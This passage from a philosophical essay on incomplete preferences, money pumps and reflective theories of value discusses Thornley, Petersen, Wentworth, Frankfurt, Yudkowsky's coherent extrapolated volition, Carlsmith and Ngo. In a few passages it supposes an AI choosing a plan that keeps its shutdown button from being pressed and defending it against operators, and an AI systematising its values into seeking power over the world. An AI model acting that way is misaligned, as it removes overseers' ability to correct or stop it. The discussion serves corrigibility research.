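Having to choose doesn't show that she is indifferent, either. She might toss a coin between law and poetry whether she is indifferent or has a gap between them, but her other choices would differ. If she has a gap and is offered law, law with an extra dollar, or poetry, she will never take plain law but might take either of the others. If she is offered law with an extra dollar, poetry, or poetry with an extra dollar, she will never take plain poetry but might still take law with the extra dollar. Someone who was indifferent between plain poetry and law with the extra dollar would always take poetry with the extra dollar. So a person's choices can reveal a gap, provided we see enough of them and don't assume that each has a single best answer.

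An observer who assumes that an agent ranks all her options will mistake a gap in her ranking for an error. Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, point out that companies train language models on people's choices between pairs of answers, usually without letting them say they can't compare the two. Someone who can't compare them may pick at random and later reverse her choice. Benavoli and colleagues prove that a system learning from her choices will then model her as imperfectly rational.

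### More than one utility function

A single utility function can't represent a gap, because of any two numbers one is higher or they are equal. A set of functions can. If U is the set, the agent's preferences are given by

A ≽ B if and only if EU(A) ≥ EU(B) for every u in U.

The agent prefers A to B only if no function in the set ranks B higher and at least one ranks A higher. If some functions rank A higher and others rank B higher, the agent has a gap between them. Robert Aumann began the study of expected utility without completeness in 1962. Juan Dubra, Fabio Maccheroni and Efe Ok later proved that preferences over lotteries can be represented by such a set if they satisfy transitivity, independence and a suitable continuity condition. Robert Nau extended the approach to agents whose probabilities are also imprecise.

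Thornley gives a small example in his comments on *Why Not Subagents?*. An agent cares about love and money, and its exchange rate between them is imprecise. At one end of the range, love has a weight of 0.4 and money 0.6, and at the other end the weights are reversed. Applied to the two careers, his numbers are these:

| Career | Love | Money | Utility if money has more weight | Utility if love has more weight |
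|---|---|---|---|---|
| Law | 0 | 10 | 6 | 4 |
| Law with a rise | 0 | 11 | 6.6 | 4.4 |
| Poetry | 10 | 0 | 4 | 6 |

Both functions rank law with the rise above law without it, but they differ on whether law is better than poetry, with or without the rise. A large enough rise would make the agent prefer law. If law scored 15 for money, its utilities would be 9 and 6, so one function would rank it above poetry and the other would rank them equal, which is enough for the agent to prefer it. The size of the gap depends on how imprecise the exchange rate is.

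Such an agent gives up very little of the standard theory. If every function ranks A above B and B above C, every function ranks A above C, so the agent's preferences can't be circular. Mixing two lotteries with the same third lottery doesn't change how any function ranks them, so the agent also satisfies independence. Its preferences pass Jeffrey's test of consistency too, because at least one assignment of utilities makes them all true. Both functions in the table do so, if we count ties as agreement.

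The argument from scarcity still poses a problem for this view. The hospital administrator spent more per life saved in some cases than in others, so people died who could have been saved with the same money. An agent with a range of exchange rates between the things it cares about might act on one rate today and another tomorrow, and so achieve less than it could have with the same resources.

### A trade that leaves the agent worse off

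The woman prefers the law job (A) to the same job with a dollar less (A−), and has no preference between the poetry job (B) and either of them. She has an offer of A. If somebody offers to swap it for B, she may agree, since she doesn't prefer A to B. If he then offers to swap B for A−, she may agree again, since she doesn't prefer B to A−. She ends up with A− when she could have kept A. Thornley calls this the single-souring money pump.

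This pump is weaker than the one for cyclic preferences. The traveller who went from Memphis to Chicago to New York and back wanted to make every trade, whereas this woman could refuse either trade without going against any preference. Thornley suggests a policy of never choosing an option worse than one she has already turned down. Having turned down A, she won't accept A−, so she keeps the poetry job.

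The policy never makes her act against her preferences, so long as her strict preferences are transitive, she knows what offers are coming and she can reason backwards from them. Suppose she turned down A to reach a choice between B and C, and the policy rules out B because B is worse than A. If she preferred B to C, C would be worse than A too, and she wouldn't have turned down A knowing that both later options were worse. So she doesn't prefer B to C, and she can take C without going against her preferences. Unlike the mother who resolved to keep her child's application at the city school, and had to turn down something she wanted when the time came, the woman with the gap uses her past choices only to decide between options she doesn't rank.

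Thornley draws a broad conclusion. Writers on AI have often claimed that "coherence theorems" show that an agent must maximise expected utility or else be liable to pursue dominated strategies. He maintains that there are no such theorems:

- The theorems of von Neumann and Morgenstern, of Savage, and of Bolker and Jeffrey concern which preferences a utility function can represent, and have nothing to do with losses.
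- Dutch book arguments, which do concern guaranteed losses, constrain an agent's probabilities and leave its preferences alone.
- Wald's complete class theorem, which Yudkowsky cites, concerns dominated policies, but it assumes from the start that the agent's preferences are complete and transitive.

Money-pump arguments connect the axioms with losses, but they aren't theorems, because they also need assumptions about how an agent makes a series of choices. Gustafsson's pumps for the other axioms assume completeness as well, so they can't be used as they stand against an agent with incomplete preferences. Thornley seems right about what the theorems contain, but money pumps might still give us reason to accept completeness. Gustafsson thinks they do, though Francis and Gustafsson acknowledge that the pumps against incomplete preferences need more assumptions than the best pumps against cyclic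 ones.

### The committee and its contract

In his essay *Why Subagents?*, Wentworth once defended incomplete preferences. He pictured an agent with such preferences as a committee whose members each have a utility function and a veto. The committee makes a trade only if every member gains. Nobody can exploit it through a cycle of trades, because no member would agree to end up worse off. He argued that financial markets are similar, since a market of traders who each maximise utility can be unexploitable even though no single utility function describes the market.

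Four years later, Wentworth and Lorell argued that this was wrong, crediting the objection to the AI researcher Nate Soares. In their example, two friends, John and David, share a pizza and can change the topping only if both agree.

| Whose utility | Sausage | Anchovy | Pepperoni | Mushroom | Cheese |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| John's | 4 | 1 | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| David's | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 |

The pair prefers pepperoni to mushroom and has a gap between anchovy and each of these. We can't treat the gaps as indifference, because the pair would then value all three toppings equally, which contradicts its preference for pepperoni over mushroom. John vetoes any change from mushroom to anchovy, and David vetoes any change from anchovy to pepperoni.

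If John and David have mushroom on 50 evenings and are offered anchovy, John vetoes the trade each time. If they have anchovy on another 50 evenings and are offered pepperoni, David vetoes it each time. If they agree beforehand to give up these vetoes, they eat anchovy on the first 50 evenings and pepperoni on the other 50, so overall pepperoni replaces mushroom. David's average utility rises from 2 to 2.5 and John's from 1.5 to 2.

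If there are 25 evenings of the first kind and 75 of the second, the same contract is bad for David, whose average falls from 2.5 to 2.25. Wentworth and Lorell solve this with a randomised contract, under which John gives up his veto for certain and David gives up his with a probability of one third. On average, they still eat 75 anchovy pizzas, and 25 mushroom pizzas become pepperoni. David's expected average rises from 2.5 to 2.75, and John's rises from 1.25 to 1.5.

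Wentworth and Lorell claim that this works whenever an agent prefers B to A and has a gap between some third option and each of them. Without such a trio, we can group the agent's options into sets, where the agent is, for practical purposes, indifferent between the options in each set. Ranking these sets gives the agent a utility function. They conclude that an agent with incomplete preferences has a reason to complete them, by a contract among its parts or by changing itself, and that only utility maximisers have no such reason.

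They describe their argument as intuitive rather than fully rigorous and list several problems with it. It assumes that the friends look far ahead when they sign the contract but not at all when they trade. The friends must also agree about which offers are likely, or there may be no probabilities that suit them both. Readers add that making contracts takes resources, and that people can't reverse some changes. John has no reason to agree to a sacrifice if the trade that would make up for it can't happen, for instance because he is dead. Many gaps that matter to people, such as those between careers or ways of life, involve choices that are hard to undo, so the contract may not help much with them.

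Thornley's main objection is that the friends lose out only because of the veto rule. That rule protects an agent from the single-souring pump but not from the single-sweetening pump, in which it can swap A for B and then B for A+, a slightly better version of A. An agent that follows the veto rule refuses the first trade, so it never gets A+. Thornley proposes the Caprice Rule, under which an agent should reject a series of trades if another available series leads to a result at least as good on every one of its utility functions and better on at least one. The agent can choose freely among the rest.

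| Trades on offer | Result if it trades only for something it prefers | Possible results under the Caprice Rule |
|---|---|---|
| A for B, then B for A− | A | A or B |
| A for B, then B for A+ | A | B or A+ |

An agent that follows the rule and can see the offers coming gains nothing by completing its preferences. An agent that can't see them coming will miss A+, but it won't know that it has missed anything and so won't feel any pressure to change. Thornley accepts that a far-sighted designer might want to complete a short-sighted agent's preferences, though even this depends on what the designer expects. Suppose the agent chooses A with probability p and B otherwise. In half of cases, choosing B would have led on to A+, so A was a mistake, and in the other half choosing A would have led on to B+. The chance of a mistake is then

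0.5p + 0.5(1 − p) = 0.5,

whatever p is. The designer can reduce it only if one case is more likely than the other. If the first has a probability of 0.6, for example, an agent that always chooses B makes a mistake only 40 per cent of the time.

Wentworth answers that an agent can look ahead without knowing exactly which offers it will get, as most agents do. Thornley replies that it can treat an uncertain future as a lottery and apply the rule to the lottery. He admits another weakness, that an agent with a gap seems to have no reason to keep it. Most agents resist changes to their preferences because the new preferences would lead them to choose things they now regard as worse. But if the woman came to prefer law to poetry, she would only start choosing something she already considered acceptable. Her gap might therefore disappear for no particular reason, even if no one could exploit it.

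### Petersen's theorems

The argument about the Caprice Rule relied on examples. In *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*, Sami Petersen (2023) set out to prove that an agent with gaps in its preferences can avoid both certain losses and missed gains. He distinguishes money pumps that force an agent to lose, because it prefers every trade in them, from those that only allow it to lose. He proves that when the outcomes of its choices are certain, even an agent that never looks ahead can't be forced into a loss if no cycle in its preferences contains a strict preference. This condition on cycles is weaker than transitivity, and it holds exactly when some complete and transitive ranking agrees with all the agent's preferences.

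He proposes a rule, Dynamic Strong Maximality, to deal with the second kind. At each step, the agent considers the plans that are acceptable by its present preferences and picks any that no other such plan beat at an earlier step. The woman with the law offer can initially plan to keep it, take the poetry job, or take the poetry job and then swap it for A−. Once she has the poetry job, her preferences allow the swap, but she keeps the job because the plan to swap was worse than keeping the law offer at the start.

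Petersen proves that an agent following this rule never ends up with a plan that is worse than another it could have carried out, whether it simply chooses the best-looking plan at each step or reasons backwards from the end. Under uncertainty, only the proof for the first kind of agent requires that the probability of an event doesn't depend on what the agent plans to do after it. Petersen also proves that without the clause about earlier steps, even an agent that reasons backwards can end up with less than it could have had.

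These results contradict the claim that avoiding dominated strategies implies maximising utility. They show that an agent with gaps in its preferences can avoid dominated strategies by following a suitable rule, though it can still lose if it follows a poor one. An agent with gaps also has to remember the options it has turned down, which an agent whose preferences satisfied all the axioms could ignore.

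### Does the rule fill the gaps?

If the rule requires the woman to stay a poet when someone offers her A−, it makes her choose between two options she doesn't rank. Over many such choices, she might come to behave exactly like someone with complete preferences, and the incompleteness of her preferences would then matter little. Petersen calls this worry trammelling.

Petersen and Eric Chen argue that this doesn't happen when an agent knows what choices lie ahead. For example, a hungry and thirsty mule that can't compare a bale of hay with a bucket of water might set off towards the hay. We can then predict where it will end up, but it could equally have gone for the water, and next time it may. The mule's preferences permitted both plans without requiring either. Petersen presents this as a conceptual argument, not a theorem.

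Petersen also proves theorems about agents that meet choices they hadn't thought of. The rule can fill gaps only if the new choices involve new options. For example, the woman may turn down law for poetry, thinking the matter closed, and then receive an unexpected offer of A−. She has to refuse it because she knew she could have had A. But suppose all the options fall into classes, so that she can compare any two options in the same class and no two in different classes. Petersen proves that her choice will always stay free among at least as many options as there are classes. In a simple case, these are the best options in each class.

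This proof assumes that comparability is transitive and that no chance events occur along the way. Thornley's love and money example violates the first assumption. The agent can compare law at a money score of 10 with law at 15, and law at 15 with poetry, but not law at 10 with poetry. We can't sort these careers into separate classes, so Petersen's bound doesn't apply. Gaps like this, which a big enough improvement would close, are probably the most common in ordinary life.

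Wentworth objects to the conceptual argument in a comment on *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*. He argues that the agent picks a plan at the outset and from then on behaves as though it had complete preferences, so the rule does all its trammelling at once. He cares about this because Thornley hopes to use preferential gaps to build AI systems that have no preference about whether their shutdown button is pressed, and so have no reason to interfere with it. Wentworth fears that a system following Petersen's rule might choose a plan that keeps the button from being pressed and then defend that plan against its operators. Petersen agrees that gaps alone aren't enough to make a system safe to shut down, and says that Thornley's proposal includes further conditions.

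The two sides are partly answering different questions. We can find a utility function that fits everything the woman does in her actual career, but not one that also fits what she would have done if the coin had landed the other way or both jobs had been slightly better. An engineer who has to live with the results of one run of a system may only need to know what it does in that run. Someone who wants to know what the woman cares about also needs to consider the choices she might equally have made, so a function that ranks poetry above law misrepresents her.

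### Gambling with options we can't compare

Gaps between outcomes raise a further question about gambles. Francis and Gustafsson consider a choice between two gambles on a fair coin:

| Gamble | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | Lawyer | Poet |
| Sweetened | Poet with an extra dollar | Lawyer with an extra dollar |

Each gamble gives the woman an even chance of either career, and the sweetened one always pays a dollar more. According to a principle called stochastic dominance, she should prefer the sweetened gamble because it gives her better chances of outcomes she prefers. But if the coin lands heads, she won't prefer being a poet with an extra dollar to being a lawyer, and if it lands tails, she won't prefer being a lawyer with an extra dollar to being a poet. Bales and colleagues, among others, defend a rival principle, which permits her to have no preference between two gambles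 if she is certain she won't prefer the outcome of the second to that of the first.

One argument for the rival principle is that she may defer to a better-informed version of herself, who would have no preference for the sweetened gamble. Francis and Gustafsson agree that she should defer when her informed self will definitely prefer one gamble, but they don't accept that she may copy every attitude her informed self would have. Suppose one gamble pays the extra dollar on heads and another pays it on tails, and she is a lawyer in either case. She should be indifferent between them before she knows how the coin landed, even though she certainly won't be once she knows.

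Another argument is that gambles matter only for the outcomes they lead to, so we should count a state of the world in favour of a gamble only if its outcome there is preferred. Francis and Gustafsson show that this leads to a cycle. Let A+ be a better version of A, with B comparable to neither, and let three states be equally likely:

| Gamble | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| G₁ | A+ | B | A |
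| G₂ | A | A+ | B |
| G₃ | B | A | A+ |

The agent prefers G₁'s outcome to G₂'s in state 1 and has a preferential gap between their outcomes in the other two states, so G₁ beats G₂. By the same reasoning, G₂ beats G₃ and G₃ beats G₁.

The cycle is also relevant to an objection to the Caprice Rule. A reader of *Why Not Subagents?* describes an agent that can keep A or swap it for B, with a 50 per cent chance that it can then swap B for A+. The reader argues that keeping A must be a mistake, because swapping leads to either B, which is no worse than A, or A+, which is better. Thornley replies that the principle behind this argument produces cycles. With his numbers for love and money, an even chance of A+ or B has utilities of 5.3 and 5.2, while A has 6 and 4. A is higher on the first utility function and lower on the second, so the agent may keep it.

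Francis and Gustafsson's positive argument starts from a person who doesn't mind which side of a fair coin goes with which of two prizes. They call her coin-flip indifferent between the prizes. They assume transitivity and Savage's sure-thing principle, under which we can ignore any state in which two gambles have the same outcome. The argument then runs as follows:

1. Coin-flip indifference is transitive. Take three equally likely states with prizes X, Z and Y, in that order. If the person is coin-flip indifferent between X and Y and between Y and Z, we can swap X with Y, then Y with Z, then X with Y again, and she won't mind any of the swaps. The order is now Z, X, Y. Only X and Z have changed places, so she is coin-flip indifferent between them too.
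2. She is coin-flip indifferent between any two prizes if one is at least as good as the other in every respect she cares about, since they pose no problem of comparison.
3. Some third career is worse than both law and poetry in every respect. By step 2 she is coin-flip indifferent between it and each of them, and so, by step 1, between law and poetry.
4. She therefore doesn't mind if we reverse the prizes in the plain gamble, so that heads makes her a poet and tails a lawyer. The sweetened gamble is better than this reversed gamble on both heads and tails, so she should prefer it to the plain one.

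The argument is valid, but some people reject its premises. For example, people who defend the Allais choices reject the sure-thing principle. Someone might also object that step 2 assumes most of the conclusion. Francis and Gustafsson reply that without step 2 we would have to give up reasoning from probabilities almost entirely, even where everything is comparable.

Representing the woman's preferences by a set of utility functions leads to the same answer. If the extra dollar adds one point for money, the plain gamble has a utility of 5 on both of Thornley's functions, while the sweetened gamble is higher on both, at 5.6 and 5.4. So she can leave the two careers unranked, but she can't leave all gambles between them unranked.

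An agent can have a gap between a sure outcome and each possible result of a gamble, yet clearly prefer the sure outcome to the gamble. In another of Francis and Gustafsson's examples, a new employee can accept a fixed offer of $160,000 a year with 35 days of holiday, or take an even chance of $100,000 with 55 days or $200,000 with 5 days. Suppose her exchange rate is imprecise, so that a day's holiday is worth anything from $1,000 to $4,000 to her. At $1,000 a day she would rank the $200,000 package above the fixed offer, and at $4,000 she would rank the 55-day package above it, so she doesn't prefer the fixed offer to either package. But the gamble averages $150,000 and 30 days, which is less of both than the fixed offer, so she should turn it down at every rate in her range.

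## The view that we care about what we would endorse on reflection

The woman who can't rank law and poetry might hope that she could if she knew more about both and thought for longer. On the reflective view, what she really cares about is what she would then endorse, whatever she says or chooses now. The view would also give us a reason to favor one of the smoker's preferences over the other when he tells his doctor one thing and does another. But its defenders have to explain why a person's considered attitudes are more truly hers than her other attitudes, and what she would have to do to consider them properly.

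### Wanting to be moved by a desire

In a 1971 paper, the philosopher Harry Frankfurt compared two drug addicts. The unwilling addict craves the drug but wants a different desire to determine what he does. Frankfurt called this a second-order volition, meaning a desire about which of one's desires to act on. The other addict, whom he called a wanton, may also have desires that conflict with his craving, such as a desire to keep his job, but he doesn't care which one he acts on. Both men take the drug, but only the unwilling addict does so against his own will.

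Frankfurt thought that only creatures with second-order volitions are persons, and that animals and small children, who lack them, are all wantons. MIT OpenCourseWare's *Frankfurt II* describes this as a bit stipulative, since we would surely still call an adult without such volitions a person.

Frankfurt later distinguished caring from desire. In a passage that Rousse quotes in *Care, Death, and Time in Heidegger and Frankfurt*, he wrote that a desire has "no inherent persistence", whereas someone who cares about a thing must think of himself as having a future. Someone can want a cigarette for only half a minute, but nobody can care about a child for so short a time. A person who cares also tries to keep caring. Most parents would refuse a pill that ended their concern for their child, even if an excellent guardian would take over and keep the child just as safe. A parent who only maximised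 the child's expected safety would refuse the pill if her indifference would make the child less safe, but would have no reason to refuse it if the guardian took over. To represent most parents' refusal, we would have to count the parent's own continued concern as part of the outcome.

In *Taking Ourselves Seriously and Getting It Right*, Frankfurt (2005) describes a father who is horrified by a sudden desire to kill the son he loves. Some philosophers hold that every desire gives a person at least a weak reason to satisfy it, so this father has a reason to shoot his son, though he has much stronger reasons not to. Frankfurt thinks this is preposterous. On his account, a desire only gives a person the problem of whether to identify with it or disown it. If the father identified with the desire, it would have some place in his order of preferences, however low, but if he disowns it, it has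 none. The difference would matter even to someone who works only with utilities, because a desire with any weight above zero would break a tie between two acts.

### Why the higher desire should count

The philosopher Gary Watson objected in 1975 that a second-order desire is only another desire. The unwilling addict has a craving and a wish to be free of it, and Frankfurt hadn't explained why the wish represents the man when the craving doesn't. If it represents him because he has a third-order desire in its favour, we can ask the same question about that desire, and so on without end. Frankfurt had said that a person can end the series by committing himself decisively to one of his desires, but Watson called this "arbitrary", as Peeters reports in *Frankfurt on Identification and Satisfaction*.

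Watson proposed that a desire expresses what a person stands for only when she values what she desires. In one example, a mother has a sudden urge to drown her screaming baby in the bath. For Watson, the urge doesn't express what she stands for because she sees nothing good in doing it, whether or not she has any desires about the urge. But he conceded in 1987 that people can do something wholeheartedly without judging it best. A man may think he ought to go home and yet stay out dancing all night without any inner struggle, in which case his judgement of what is best doesn't settle what he stands for.

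Frankfurt admitted that his talk of decisive commitment had been "terribly obscure", and tried again with an analogy. Someone who adds up a column of figures can sensibly stop checking the total once he is confident that further checks would give the same answer. In the same way, a person can stop examining a desire when he is sure that more reflection wouldn't change his mind. Experimenters can test such confidence by asking people to reconsider their choices. A weakness of the analogy is that rechecking a sum is useful because there is a correct total, whereas Frankfurt doesn't suppose that there is a correct answer about which desires to side with.

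In later work Frankfurt said that a person identifies with a desire if he is satisfied with it, meaning that he has no tendency to try to change it. Frankfurt describes this state as the default, so the person needn't do anything to reach it. Peeters accepts that these answers stop the regress but denies that they are enough to make someone a person. They also count too many desires as a person's own. The woman whose partner has manipulated her into wanting above all to please him might be satisfied with that desire. The philosopher Scanlon mentions the possibility that a desire is truly ours because of its role in our lives or its relation to our other desires, rather than because we freely adopted it. The woman's desire to please her partner could pass this test too, since she has arranged her life around it.

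The woman might well reject the desire if she understood how she came to have it. Frankfurt holds that whatever a person cares about is important to him, but according to *The Moral. The Personal, and the Importance of What We Care About* (2002), caring can blind a person to what is really important to him. If that is right, whoever judges his concerns should know more than he does.

### Better-informed advisers

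In 1986 the philosopher Peter Railton described Lonnie, a man travelling abroad who feels ill and longs for a glass of milk. Lonnie doesn't realise that he is dehydrated and that milk will make him feel worse. If he knew the facts, he would want himself to drink clear fluids. Railton proposed that what is good for a person is what he would want himself to want if he considered his actual situation with full and vivid information and made no errors of reasoning. The definition uses "want" twice because an informed person needs different things from an uninformed one. For example, a tourist who knew everything about a city would not need a guidebook, but she would want her uninformed self to want one.

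In *Dispositional theories of value* (Lewis 2009, originally from 1989), David Lewis holds that something is a value exactly when we would tend to value it under ideal conditions. He takes valuing something to be desiring to desire it, so his definition includes Frankfurt's second-order desire. Conditions are ideal when we have imagined the thing as fully as possible.

In the same symposium, Michael Smith (1989) offered a theory of this kind about what is right, and said that it didn't compete with Lewis's. He later extended it to what a person has reason to do, using an example from Watson. A man has just lost badly at squash. If he were fully rational, he would calmly walk over and shake his opponent's hand. But he is so angry that he would hit his opponent with the racket if he went near him. His rational self would therefore advise him to leave the court.

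| Theory | What it defines | Who judges | What the judge must want |
|---|---|---|---|
| Railton's | What is good for a person | The same person, fully informed and reasoning without error | That his actual self should want it |
| Lewis's | What is a value | People like the speaker, after imagining it fully | To desire it |
| Smith's | What a person has reason to do | Every fully rational person, with true beliefs and coherent desires | That the person should do it in his actual circumstances |

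The theories can have different implications for the smoker. Suppose that, if he were fully informed, he would still want to smoke and would want his actual self to want it too, but most people would not. On Railton's theory, smoking is good for him. On Lewis's, whether smoking is a value depends on who counts as "we", so it could be a value for people like him and not for others. Smith thinks the smoker has a reason to smoke, or a reason not to, only if all fully rational people would agree about what to do in his circumstances.

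None of the three set out to define caring, and saying that a person cares about whatever her informed self would endorse goes further than they do. *On the limits of idealized values* (Carlsmith 2021) gives the example of Betty, who feels passionately about a cause but would reject that passion if she learned that it came from a wish to impress her friend Beatrice. If Betty is now giving up her evenings for the cause, it seems better to say that she cares about it and would stop if she understood herself than to say that she doesn't care. Full information can also reveal that the object of a concern doesn't exist, as it did for the woman who wanted her dead father to be happy in heaven. The reflective view is more convincing as an account of which concerns a person would stand by than of which concerns she has.

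### What humanity would want

In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Yudkowsky (2004) applied the same idea to humanity as a whole, looking for something good for a superintelligent AI to do. In his first example, Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A, but the diamond is in box B. Giving Fred box A wouldn't help him. We can safely say he wants box B, because a Fred who knew where the diamond was would be so much like the actual Fred.

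But suppose Fred is a hunter-gatherer who has never heard of AI, and we want to know how he would like one to be designed. He would need years of education before he had a view, and he might end up with any of several. Yudkowsky uses "distance" for how hard it would be to explain Fred's eventual view to the present Fred, and "spread" for how unpredictable that view is. He uses "muddle" for cases in which Fred would complain whatever happened, for example because he wants a banana only when he doesn't have one.

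Yudkowsky proposed that the AI should carry out what people would want if they "knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were", and had grown up further together. The clause about the people we wish we were covers cases where a person's desires conflict with their ideals. Suppose Fred decides to kill Steve and says it is because Steve hurts people. His real reason is that he hates Steve, but he believes that hatred never justifies killing and hopes to become someone who hates nobody. If he hated less, his plan would horrify him, so Yudkowsky doesn't count the killing as part of what Fred wants.

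"Coherent" in the name of the proposal means agreement among people, not consistency with the axioms of expected utility. A strong and clear wish of 10 per cent of people might outweigh a weak and muddled wish of 60 per cent. The AI would also need less agreement to prevent something than to bring it about. If there were an 80 per cent chance that people's distant future selves would prize cheesecake, for reasons nobody alive could understand, the AI shouldn't fill people's lives with cheesecake, but it probably should stop them destroying the cheesecake they have. If people's wishes were too chaotic to extrapolate, it should stop and call a programmer. In the later Arbital article *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, Yudkowsky limits the AI to what most existing people would predictably want in common.

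Yudkowsky didn't recommend that people treat each other this way, since they are too bad at extrapolating and too fond of running other people's lives. If Fred has heard the argument and still disagrees, Yudkowsky thinks a friend should drop the matter.

### Advisers who have lived every life

To compare two lives, an adviser presumably has to know what each is like from the inside. The philosopher David Sobel argued in 1994 that no single person could know this about every life open to her. He considered an Amish woman who has never heard of the alternatives to her way of life. Part of what her life is like depends on her not knowing about them. An adviser who tried out the lives one after another would remember the earlier ones, so she wouldn't experience an Amish childhood as the woman did. Even if she forgot each life before starting the next and recovered all the memories at the end,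 she would have to compare the lives from some point of view, and each life may have given her a different one.

Connie Rosati argued in 1995 that people with different characters respond differently to the same information. A timid person may be unable to appreciate an explorer's life without becoming bolder. An adviser who could appreciate every life would have to be so unlike the person she advised that this person could reasonably ask why the adviser's wishes should matter to them.

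Many decisions, though, don't require knowing every life. The woman choosing between law and poetry needs a good sense of only two careers, and she can get some of that by talking to lawyers and poets. L. A. Paul's *Transformative Experience* (2014) poses a problem even for a choice between two options. Paul argues that a childless woman can't know what having a child of her own will be like until she has one, and that having one may change what she wants. Suppose she now prefers to stay childless but would be glad to be a mother once the child was born. An adviser who has never had a child lacks the relevant experience, while one who has had a child shares the mother's preferences rather than those of the woman asking. Paul suggests that the woman should ask whether she wants to find out, for its own sake, who she would become, rather than ask which life she would endorse.

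### Two summers in a different order

The order in which a person learns things could also affect what she would endorse on reflection. In the example of the woman choosing between law and poetry, Thornley gives law a score of 10 for money and poetry a score of 10 for love. The woman starts with a weight on love of anywhere from 0.4 to 0.6, with the rest on money.

She spends one summer with poets and another at a law firm. Suppose whichever summer comes first determines her weights, and she interprets the other in light of it. If she begins with the poets, she gives love a weight of 0.7, and the lawyers later seem to her well paid but miserable. If she begins at the firm, she gives love a weight of 0.3, and the poets later seem to her unable to pay their rent.

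| Order | Final weight of love | Utility of law | Utility of poetry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poets, then law firm | 0.7 | 3 | 7 |
| Law firm, then poets | 0.3 | 7 | 3 |

Either way, she ends up with the same information about the two careers and a complete ranking of them that satisfies the axioms. She endorses the ranking, and repeating either summer wouldn't change it. So information, coherence and stability don't determine which career she really prefers.

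If we decide that both results are legitimate, we can represent her by both utility functions together, and she again has a preferential gap, wider than the one she started with. At the start, law would have needed a money score of 15 to be at least as good as poetry on every weighting she might use. Now it would need more than 23. Reflection has made it less clear what she should do now, even though each of her possible future selves is more decided. How often real people's reflection works like this is an empirical question, but many of us could name a friend or a book that sent us one way when we might easily have gone another.

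### Many possible selves

Carlsmith argues that the main difficulty for the reflective view is saying which process of reflection counts. People have no utility function written down in their heads that we could read instead of asking what they would want in ideal conditions, so we have to start from their conflicting attitudes. Both a long argument and a blow to the head would change those attitudes, and we need a reason to trust only the change the argument makes.

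We could choose a process without asking the person, for example by asking what she would endorse if she knew all the facts. But she still wouldn't know how much weight to give a principle that conflicts with her intuitions. Knowing all the facts would also take an enormous mind. Joe Carlsmith imagines a version of himself with a brain the size of a galaxy, who wants to fill the world with something he can only compare to happiness and to abstract jazz. It tells him that creating a world of happy puppies instead would be a terrible mistake. Carlsmith can't say whether the being has discovered something precious or gone wrong.

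We could use the process of reflection that the person now favours. But she may be undecided about that too, or she may find that the process would lead her to give up something she treasures, and she might reasonably distrust it for that reason. Asking which process she would choose after ideal reflection is circular, because we would already need to know which process is ideal. Her approval of a process afterwards isn't enough either, because successful brainwashing could also make her approve of it.

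One reply is that the many possible outcomes of reflection may overlap a good deal. Carlsmith thinks that hardly any of his plausible future selves would want to torture cats or spend their resources on eating bricks, so he would be making a mistake if he did either. Similarly, both future selves of the woman with two careers would reject a third career that was worse paid and less fulfilling than either law or poetry. This agreement is enough for many practical purposes, and it fits Yudkowsky's idea that an AI needs less consensus to prevent things than to promote them.

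But the reply doesn't help her choose between law and poetry, which is what she wanted reflection for. It also requires us to say which future selves are plausible, and we will probably use our present values to do that. A person who is very unsure of her values may lose little by deferring to whatever most of these selves would say, but someone with firm convictions could lose something she thinks worth fighting for.

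Carlsmith concludes that imagined future selves can advise us but have no final authority. A friend worried that his ideal self might turn out to be like Voldemort, the villain of the Harry Potter books. Carlsmith thinks the friend could simply refuse to become that person, even if every method of reflection led there. In his view, people have to partly create their values, not just discover them. He admits that he hasn't fully worked out how such a choice can be more than arbitrary.

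### How values might become coherent

In *Value systematization*, the AI researcher Richard Ngo describes how people can make their values more coherent by reinterpreting them as special cases of a simpler, broader value. For example, someone who objects to several kinds of damage to nature may come to think of herself as an environmentalist. Ngo's clearest example is the utilitarian, who starts with much the same moral intuitions as everyone else and comes to care mainly about maximising welfare.

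Ngo thinks people who systematise their values are trading off simplicity against conservatism, meaning keeping the values they already have. Utilitarians give simplicity unusual weight and accept conclusions that most people reject. People also systematise some concerns more than others. They often look for principles behind their moral views but rarely feel the need for a theory of their taste in food. Values can also become narrower. For example, someone who starts out caring about friendship in general may gradually come to care mainly about a few friends. Ngo wants to predict what AI systems may come to value, and he worries that an AI that valued curiosity and stockpiling resources might systematise these into the goal of gaining power over the world.

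If Ngo is right, reflection doesn't lead everyone towards the same kind of coherence. A parent who reflects on her concern for her child might decide that it is an instance of concern for all children, and that her own child has no special claim on her. Her values would then be simpler, but many parents would say that she had lost the concern she began with. Other parents might reflect just as carefully and still believe that their own children have a special claim on them.

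People may also invent some of the coherence. In *Do humans derive values from fictitious imputed coherence?*, Tsvi Benson-Tilsen (writing as tsvibt, 2022) suggests that people look at their past behaviour, ask what a coherent agent who behaved that way would have been trying to do, and adopt the answer as a goal. Someone who has helped a neighbour a few times, for no particular reason, might conclude that the neighbour matters to her and begin to care about him. The idea would explain why people who agree to display a small sign are much more likely to accept a big ugly one later. It also fits the finding, which Lee and Holyoak (2024) describe as highly robust, that people's ratings of two options tend to move further apart after they choose between them.

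Benson-Tilsen doubts whether his hypothesis rules much out. He uses the fear of snakes as an example. Infants pay special attention to snakes, and an older child might explain this to herself by deciding that snakes are dangerous, but she could equally have decided that they are good to eat. People also sometimes treat a good deed as permission to behave worse afterwards, which is the opposite of what the hypothesis suggests. He proposes a way to distinguish the hypothesis from the theory that people only display values to impress others. If people have really adopted the goals, they should keep pursuing them when nobody is watching.

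Armstrong and Mindermann found that an outside observer faces the same difficulty as the child with snakes, because the same behaviour fits many different goals. An observer can guess a person's goal wrongly, but if the person guesses her own goal and then adopts it, her guess becomes true. The smoker could look back on twenty years of cigarettes, conclude that he must enjoy smoking, and endorse the habit from then on. Another smoker with the same history might notice how often he had tried to stop, and conclude that he had wanted to give up all along.

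## The view that preferences are formed in the act of choosing

The smoker who concludes that he must have enjoyed smoking all along is making up a preference to explain his past. Some psychologists think people also make up preferences whenever they meet an unfamiliar question. A parent can say at once that she wants her child to be safe. But if we ask what she would pay to cut the risk of an injury from 3 in 10,000 to 2 in 10,000, she probably has no figure in mind and will have to make one up, and her answer may depend on how we ask.

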